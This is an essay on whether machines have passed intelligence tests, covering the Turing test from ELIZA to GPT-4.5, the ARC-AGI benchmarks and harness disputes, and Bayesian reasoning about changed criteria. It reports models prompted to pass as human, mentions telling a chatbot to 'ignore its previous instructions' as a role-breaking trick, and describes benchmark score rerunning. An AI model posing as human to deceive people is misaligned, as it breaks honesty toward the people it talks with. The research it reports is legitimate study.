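Turing expected critics to grant that machines could do everything mentioned so far but insist they would never do X, where X might be falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream. Even if someone explained how a machine could do X, he thought, the critics would find the method "rather base". He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Machines met his forecast about the imitation game roughly 25 years late, and people still dispute that machines think.

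### ELIZA, PARRY and the Loebner Prize

The first programs that people mistook for humans were very simple. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, played a psychotherapist by finding keywords in the user's sentence and turning them into a question. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Some users confided in it, to Weizenbaum's dismay. Wellyanto and colleagues note that he objected when people treated the program as a candidate for Turing's test. He had written in 1966 that once someone explains how such a program works, "its magic crumbles away".

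A few years later the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY's interviews from those of real patients. So a machine had fooled expert judges by the early 1970s, but only in a setting where evasive and odd answers were normal.

The Loebner Prize, launched by the businessman Hugh Loebner in 1990, turned the test into an annual contest whose rules became stricter in some ways and looser in others. The first contests confined each conversation to one topic, which the contestant chose. PC Therapist, which won in 1991 with the topic "whimsical conversation", fooled five of the ten judges. The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995. Judges at first had only a few minutes for each program, but by 2010 they had 25 minutes to talk to a program and a person side by side.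 Loebner also offered $25,000 for a program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person and that could convince them the person was the computer. Nobody ever won it. The last contest, in 2019, had no human competitors, and members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs.

Many researchers despised the Loebner Prize. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it a publicity stunt and offered a reward to anyone who could stop it. Critics usually complained that short conversations with unqualified judges rewarded tricks. They said this from the early 1990s, long before any program did well enough to threaten them.

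### The Eugene Goostman announcement

On 7 June 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London, 33% of 30 judges took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human after five-minute conversations. The organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing Test for the first time.

Goostman's programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, so judges could attribute its poor English and ignorance to its age and nationality. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4". It also often changed the subject.

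Critics rightly objected that Warwick had turned a forecast into a pass mark, but he hadn't invented the 30% mark to suit his result. Contest organizers had been using it for years. His claim to be first was weaker, because by the same mark PC Therapist had passed in 1991, and another chatbot, Cleverbot, had won 59% of the votes at a festival in India in 2011. Warwick answered that his event was different because the conversations were unrestricted, independently verified and more numerous. Those conditions were reasonable, but Turing's forecast didn't include them.

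The score was also weak statistical evidence. Ten judges out of 30 is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 51%. The same bot had scored 29% in a similar contest in 2012, so about one judge separated a near miss from a historic success.

Gary Marcus, whose lists of language-model failures later became part of the argument over GPT-3, said in 2014 that Goostman worked by misdirection. He proposed that a machine with broad intelligence should be able to watch a television programme and answer questions about it. If he ever relied on short conversations as a test, he had stopped more than ten years before a language model passed one convincingly.

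### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, first tried a version of the test in which the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. But they judged real people human more often than they did GPT-4, so the 54% rate did not make the model indistinguishable from a person.

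Jones and Bergen then ran the test with three players, as Turing had proposed. They released the first results in March 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added longer games.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers from the research platform Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The 1,023 rounds lasted a median of 4.2 minutes and eight messages. The software delayed the machines' replies so that speed wouldn't give them away.

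Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also received a persona prompt to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

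| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen had stated in advance that a machine would pass if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. Both models with the persona passed in both groups. Warwick's bar of 30% was much lower. With the two groups combined, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have cleared it even without the persona, and among online workers ELIZA came within three points of it.

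A small sample makes their rule easier to pass. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games with online workers, or 42%, which was not significantly below 50%. The same rate over 400 games would have been significantly below 50%. The GPT-4.5 result with the persona doesn't depend on this weakness, because it was significantly above 50% in both groups.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4o only without the persona, so its poor result in the table doesn't show that GPT-4.5 is three times as convincing.

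### What a rate above 50% means

A win rate of 73% means that interrogators comparing GPT-4.5 with a real person usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or departs from their idea of a machine, so the result can't mean that the model is more human than a human. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen add that real people might have done better if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

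*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform people and can do no better than 50%. The objection has some merit. Interrogators were wrong about GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would have beaten chance, which means the conversations contained clues that they misread. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ from one another too, and that some would beat others at seeming human. Turing's wording supports their reply, since he asked only whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

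The interrogators seldom tested the machine's intellect, asking about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and making small talk in 61%. Few people tried the two most successful approaches, which were typing something bizarre and telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, a common trick for breaking a chatbot out of its role.

### Longer and harder versions

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and games that had to last fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Even with the extra time, interrogators mistook GPT-5 and LLaMa for the human in most games, though GPT-5's lead over people was smaller than GPT-4.5's had been in the shorter games.

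A Finnish experiment is more striking because the researchers had put on record that they expected the machine to fail. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, reasoned that a model would know less everyday Finnish than American English. They also had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own role prompt from the instructions given to human players. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges who relied on language did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

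Although sessions lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, each judge asked only about five questions on average and had to answer another judge's questions at the same time. There were also so few verdicts that the true rate of correct answers could be as high as two-thirds.

Wellyanto and colleagues, reasoning that models now do well at Turing's game, proposed a harder one in which the machine must imitate a particular person to people who know that person. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. When the system competed with the real researcher, judges picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed with a friend also imitating the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The contest with the real researcher is closer to Turing's original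 design, in which the machine takes the impostor's place against someone telling the truth.

Other versions have given mixed results:

- In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people picked out the real online group discussion 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier.
- With speech, in *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right about 73% of the time.
- 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026) reports that 26 of 54 people took an AI made by the company Tavus for a real person on a video call. Tavus called this the first pass of a "video Turing test", but the call lasted one minute.
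- Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 short tests on six tasks, from conversation to estimating colours.

The main gap in the evidence is tests with expert judges. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is to find the people who are best at spotting machines and use only them as judges. Jones and Bergen still listed expert judges as future work in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen describe what may be the closest test so far, a 2025 test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and facts of climbing right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

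### Objections from before any machine passed

The objection that machines lack consciousness is older than the test. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written the poem. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person. He pointed out that we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to withhold it from a machine that could discuss its sonnet sensibly.

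John Searle tried to refute that reply with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He imagines himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so it doesn't understand either.

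The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say this just puts the larger system inside him. The disagreement is about whether carrying out the right process can amount to understanding, and it can't be settled by a conversation. But Searle had already granted in 1980 that a machine might pass the test, and said that this would not change his mind.

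The philosopher Ned Block objected to the test in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). A typed conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, so programmers could in principle write down every sensible one. Each time the judge typed a sentence, the machine would find a stored conversation that matched everything so far and print its next line. Such a machine would pass, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

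Block knew that nobody could build the machine. If a judge could choose among 1,000 sensible messages at each of eleven turns, roughly the length of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute conversations, the table would need 10³³ branches. A language model is far too small to be such a table. Block's argument refutes the claim that passing guarantees intelligence, but passing could still be good evidence of intelligence when a machine of realistic size does it. Unlike Searle, Block could be satisfied by a computer if researchers looked inside it and found the right kind of processing.

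### Objections from afterwards

*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes between people who think language models passed the Turing Test and show signs of intelligence, people who think the models passed without being intelligent, and people who deny that the models passed.

Those who deny that machines have passed the Turing Test often say that the version used was too easy. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* dismisses earlier successes as optimisation for "a very simple version of the Turing test". This comes closest to raising the bar after the event, but complaints about hasty, unskilled judges date from the first Loebner contests, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had agreed on much longer interviews for their 2002 wager. It is fair to want a stricter test, but not to claim that Turing's always required experts or several hours.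 He wrote of an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning, and later said that the jury should not be experts.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Large language models pass the Turing test* responded well, conceding that Turing should decide what "Turing Test" means but arguing that a stricter version from a forecasting question was a better sign of AGI.

Another objection was that people had coached the machine by giving it a persona prompt. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions and that a model with none would admit to being an AI. They accept that the models' failure without the persona matters, because it suggests that the models couldn't work out for themselves how to seem human. The Finnish result weakens the objection for newer models, since ChatGPT 5.2 passed with a role it had written itself.

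After GPT-4.5 passed, the experimenters changed their minds about what passing shows. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures" and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He and Jones did not withdraw the pass, and they had evidence for the new interpretation. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with or without the persona, yet the persona raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. The increase therefore didn't come from intelligence in the sense Turing had in mind when he suggested questions about chess and sums.

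The charge of moving the goalposts fits someone who once said that passing the test would be enough and now says it isn't, without a reason of this kind. It doesn't fit Searle or Block, and it fits Marcus poorly. It probably fits many of the people who cited the test casually for decades, but they rarely wrote down what they would concede if a machine passed.

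## What happens when a test's makers replace it each time it is solved?

The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmarks have replaced their test twice as AI systems closed in on the top score, and they are preparing another replacement. They do this openly, publishing results from human testers with each version and warning that a high score won't prove a machine has AGI. Critics complain that nobody can ever pass such a test.

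### Intelligence as efficient learning

The series began with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet argued that researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games. A developer can give a machine almost any level of skill at such a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. The score then reflects what the developer put in and is a poor guide to how the machine would cope with something new.

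He proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging over many tasks, his formula comes to roughly this:

learning efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people who have never played cards learn the same game to the same standard, one after five rounds and the other after fifty. On this measure, the first is more intelligent. The fraction's numerator limits the credit a system earns on tasks that closely resemble its practice.

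Chollet also used the definition to respond to the AI effect, with an argument similar to Melanie Mitchell's objection to giving machines bar exams. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks, but a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet thought people who accused critics of moving the goalposts had confused the process of intelligence with its product. He concluded that no task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

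He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI, as a task of that kind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape moves across the grid until it touches a blue one. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid, choosing the size of the resulting grid and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, and the solver gets three tries.

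The puzzles require no language or schooling. They rely on knowledge Chollet considered nearly innate, such as that objects hold together, how to count small numbers, and what symmetry looks like. He kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. His evidence that humans could solve the puzzles was thin at first, because it came from three people with high IQs who had solved every puzzle between them. He wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the test.

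### The o3 result and the second version

For several years, language models' results supported his claim. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. Entrants in public competitions did better with other methods. The 2020 winner reached about 20% by trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%, from systems that trained further on each puzzle's examples while solving it.

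ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Only the lower-scoring run fell within the existing $10,000 spending limit set by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the benchmarks. ARC Prize later estimated that o3 cost about $26 a puzzle in the cheaper run and $4,560 in the other, while a person cost about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the 1,000-puzzle test's public training puzzles, which had always been available for that purpose.

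Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. He also wrote that passing ARC-AGI did not amount to achieving AGI, that ARC Prize had repeated this dozens of times that year, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. If he had been saying so all year, he wasn't inventing an excuse. But in his 2019 paper, he had claimed that the puzzles allowed fair comparisons of general intelligence between people and machines. Someone who had read only the paper could reasonably have expected a pass to mean more.

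In the same post he announced that ARC Prize would be "raising the bar" with ARC-AGI-2. The new version had been in development since 2022, so o3 didn't prompt it. ARC Prize had offered a grand prize for an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. By December 2024, a combination of many competition entries could score 81% on the first version's private puzzles. More awkwardly, the 2025 contest kept the 85% mark but used the harder puzzles, which put the prize far out of reach again.

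ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles use the same kind of grid but combine several rules or apply one rule in stages. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version. More than 400 untrained people tried them, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people could solve every one. Chollet had guessed that o3 would score below 30%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released, which was not the one he had tested, scored no more than 3% at the settings described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and only 41% to 53% on the original puzzles.

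The second version didn't last long either. The best 2025 competition entry scored 24%, but entries could use only a little computing power, and commercial systems were improving faster. In November 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* described results from the company Poetiq that suggested the first version was effectively solved. By March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, both versions were effectively saturated.

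ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from practice. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The puzzles then measure a practised skill rather than how well a system learns something new. Chollet made the same complaint about chess. The colour code is evidence about one model's training data and doesn't show how much practice raised anyone's score, but it is still a better reason to replace a test than the fact that machines were passing it.

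### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, such as direction keys or a click. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover how to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The designers wanted to test whether a system can explore, work out the goal for itself and plan.

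The scoring puts a version of Chollet's efficiency into numbers by counting moves. For each level a machine completes, its score is:

level score = (human baseline moves / machine's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops a lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, while ARC Prize announced that humans could solve 100% of the games. The two figures measure different things. The formula for machines squares the ratio of the baseline number of moves to the machine's, so a machine that finished every level in four times the baseline would score only about 6%. The human figure means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists attempts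 and successes for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, two of fourteen people finished. So the typical tester failed the typical game, and the private games are harder. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the formula used for machines. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is consistent with the completion rates.

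The ARC-AGI-3 technical report stated in advance that a system would beat the benchmark when it matched or exceeded human efficiency, averaged over private games it had not seen before. ARC Prize also said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI.

By 20 April, ARC Prize had also changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median among players who completed it. It explained that in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the best possible score. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that a perfect total was still possible after one weak level. These changes lowered the bar after launch, but they added only about half a percentage point to scores at the time, and no leading model was close to passing. They may have helped later systems more, since the median player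 is easier to match than the second-best.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the advance condition on 3 September 2026, less than six months after launch, if one accepts the harness it used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Both scores are from the 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish but must send to a company's servers to test its models.

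| Effort setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the 98.6% run, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a harder standard than the average tester. ARC Prize admitted it had expected that machines would eventually solve games but still need far more exploration than people.

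The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the software sends the model a new request for each one. The standard harness carries over any notes the model writes, but not its private reasoning. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and uses "compaction", which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation.

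ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also had good reason to be wary of software that helps the model. In early testing, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the high score was the researchers' own, since they had designed the harness around a few public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got older models to about 99% on the public games with software that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

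OpenAI argued for preserving reasoning five weeks before Astra appeared, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models with these settings and uses them in its products.

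Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if companies report them and the cost. He acknowledged that allowing these settings makes it harder to compare companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The higher score seems the better guide for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, and a person who forgot it every few seconds would play badly. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with each other. It also sets a condition that Astra hasn't met, because ARC Prize expects a real AGI to manage without the extra memory.

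Neither score shows that Astra learns as efficiently as a person by Chollet's full definition. His formula counts all of a system's experience, including its training, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves within the game. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't discuss whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. In money terms, the 99.9% run was less efficient than a person, costing about $340 a game compared with roughly $13 for a human attempt.

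The comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had repeated the comparison, and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.

The revisions Forlini reported affected five other figures in OpenAI's launch post. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Sol's result on the security test ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, at a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The other two changes raised Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice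 "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain any later revision. The revisions don't affect the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because ARC Prize ran those tests itself.

### The December results and a fourth version

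The prize for reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 finally had a winner on 4 December 2026, the date ARC Prize had set for the year's results. Yi-Chia Chen's system, running offline, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, as EconoTimes reports in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*. Faisal (2026) adds in *ARC Prize 2026* that three other teams passed 85%. In a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3, the best entry scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

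The commercial models had improved again, but the gap between harnesses remained. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% on the standard harness, without it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, the benchmark looks close to saturated when reasoning is preserved, where the two reported scores are near the ceiling, but the standard harness still separates the models clearly.

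ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea because existing ones aren't enough. In September, ARC Prize had said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve itself further.

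### The end of FrontierMath's hardest tier

The saturation of FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, caused much less argument. When Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The revision means the two scores don't come from exactly the same test, but it can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

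This was a test of skill by Chollet's definition. It shows that a machine can do mathematics most people can't attempt, but not how much training the machine needed. ARC-AGI is nearly the reverse, since its makers look for tasks that ordinary people can do and machines can't. A system could do very well on one and poorly on the other, as Sol's results seemed to show until OpenAI changed the settings.

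Once a model has answered all of FrontierMath's prepared questions, researchers can also give it problems that nobody has solved, without designing a new kind of test. ARC Prize has to design a new kind of test each time. It also put "AGI" in the name of its benchmark, so every high score raises the question of whether AGI has arrived. Epoch could retire a set of mathematics problems without having to answer that question.

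### Whether anyone can pass the series

ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its technical report calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". On this view, a benchmark that every leading system has solved can no longer measure the remaining gap, and the sensible response is to make a harder one.

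Much of the record makes it hard to argue that ARC Prize changed its criterion merely to keep a conclusion. It was developing the second version of the test before o3, and the third before the second came out. Each new version kept roughly the same idea of intelligence, and ARC Prize did not withdraw the old scores. When Astra matched human efficiency, ARC Prize wrote that the model had cleared the bar and admitted that its expectation had been wrong.

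The complaint that nobody can pass is strongest against the way ARC Prize has used the results. When it released the human data for ARC-AGI-3, with models scoring below 1%, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize thus treated failure as proof that AGI hadn't arrived, but didn't treat a pass five months later as proof that it had. This reasoning is sound if the games test something necessary but not sufficient for AGI, but it means that a series of such tests can never show that AGI has arrived.

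*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may define intelligence so narrowly that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize concedes part of this, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. These limits are a fair reason to deny that Astra's score proves AGI, but they applied equally in March, when the low scores were supposed to be evidence about AGI.

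Researchers can respond to a high score by re-examining the old test instead of building a harder one. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the original 2019 puzzles to test whether a model that finds the right rule can also reuse it in closely related tasks. A model that couldn't would have given the right answer without really acquiring the skill. This kind of check could confirm an earlier pass or show that it meant less than it seemed, which a new set of games can't do.

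In his post on o3, Chollet wrote that we'll know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI, and at that point the series of tests would end. Machines could meet that condition, but he didn't say who should try to create the tasks or how long those people should keep failing before everyone accepts that it's impossible.

The condition also limits what ARC-AGI-4 can show. Most people have never had an important new idea on demand, and nobody has recursively improved themselves. If ordinary testers can easily do the new tasks and machines can't, Chollet's gap still exists. If the testers fail too, a low machine score won't measure the gap between AI and ordinary people, and ARC Prize will have changed the comparison group as well as the test.

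## When is it justified to change a criterion after it has been met?

People who drop a test after a machine passes it usually say they have learned something about the test. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests that, rather than moving the goalposts, such revisions may "simply reflect an increasing understanding of what intelligence is". That can be true, and probability theory shows when. But anyone who dislikes a result can say the same thing, so readers need a way to check the claim.

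### How much a pass should change your mind

A test is evidence of an ability only if systems with the ability pass it more often than systems without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact:

P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) / P(pass)

The vertical bar means "given that", and P(pass) is the chance that any system passes, whether or not it has general intelligence.

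Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, and we think that 10% of them, or 100, have general intelligence. A general system passes the test 95% of the time, so 95 of the 100 pass. We believe that the other systems pass only 5% of the time, so 45 of the remaining 900 pass. Of the 140 systems that pass, 95 are general, so a pass raises the probability that a system has general intelligence from 10% to about 68%.

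Then researchers examine the systems that passed and find many that can do almost nothing else. They work out that 60% of the systems without general intelligence pass, or 540 of the 900. That brings the total that pass to 635, and the same 95 general systems make up only 15% of them.

This doesn't move the goalposts, because the pass mark and the meaning of "general" are the same. Only the estimate of how often systems without general ability pass has changed, and it makes a pass much weaker evidence of general ability. Hofstadter's belief about chess failed in roughly this way when Deep Blue turned out to be good only at chess.

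The new estimate also raises the share of failing systems that are general, from 0.6% (five of 860) to 1.4% (five of 365).

| Probability of general intelligence | If other systems pass 5% of the time | If other systems pass 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% |
| After a pass | 68% | 15% |
| After a failure | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The change in the bottom row looks small because the probability was already low. For someone who started at 50%, a failure would lower the probability to 5% under the old estimate but only to 11% under the new one. A critic who spent years citing machines' failures on a test, and who now calls the test weak, should therefore give those failures less weight too.

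But the new estimate weakens a failure as evidence less than it weakens a pass. Under the old estimate, a pass multiplied the odds of general intelligence by 19 and a failure divided them by 19. Under the new one, a pass multiplies them by only about 1.6, but a failure still divides them by 8. A critic can therefore consistently treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as weak evidence, provided that general systems almost never fail the test. If a general system might fail because the harness discards its notes, a failure is much weaker evidence.

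*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes mistakes on both sides. Optimists treat rising scores as rising intelligence even after researchers have shown that test questions leaked, while sceptics treat a low score on one benchmark as evidence that language models can never have the ability. The sceptics' conclusion would be too strong even with the original, better test, because one system's failure is only weak evidence about later systems.

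The example's weak point is that it doesn't explain how anyone knows that the systems that passed lack general intelligence. If the critic's only reason for thinking so is that they are machines, the 60% figure just restates the critic's opinion. Someone who starts with a probability of zero will stay at zero after any number of passes, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the starting probability.

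### Blaming the theory or the instrument

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described this problem in physics. He imagined astronomers testing a theory of gravity by tracking distant objects with a radio telescope. If the positions contradict the theory, the observation shows only that the theory is inconsistent with the account of radio waves the astronomers used to calculate those positions, and either may be wrong.

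An argument about a machine that has passed a test has the same form. These three statements can't all be true: "anything that passes this test is intelligent", "this machine passed", and "this machine isn't intelligent". Developers usually give up the third statement, and critics usually give up the first. Someone who suspects that the questions leaked gives up the second.

Blaming the measurement is sometimes right even when it looks like special pleading. In the nineteenth century, supporters of William Prout's hypothesis held that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5 because their purified samples were a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. The chemists had wrongly assumed that the samples contained only one kind, which made Prout's supporters seem to be ignoring a plain fact.

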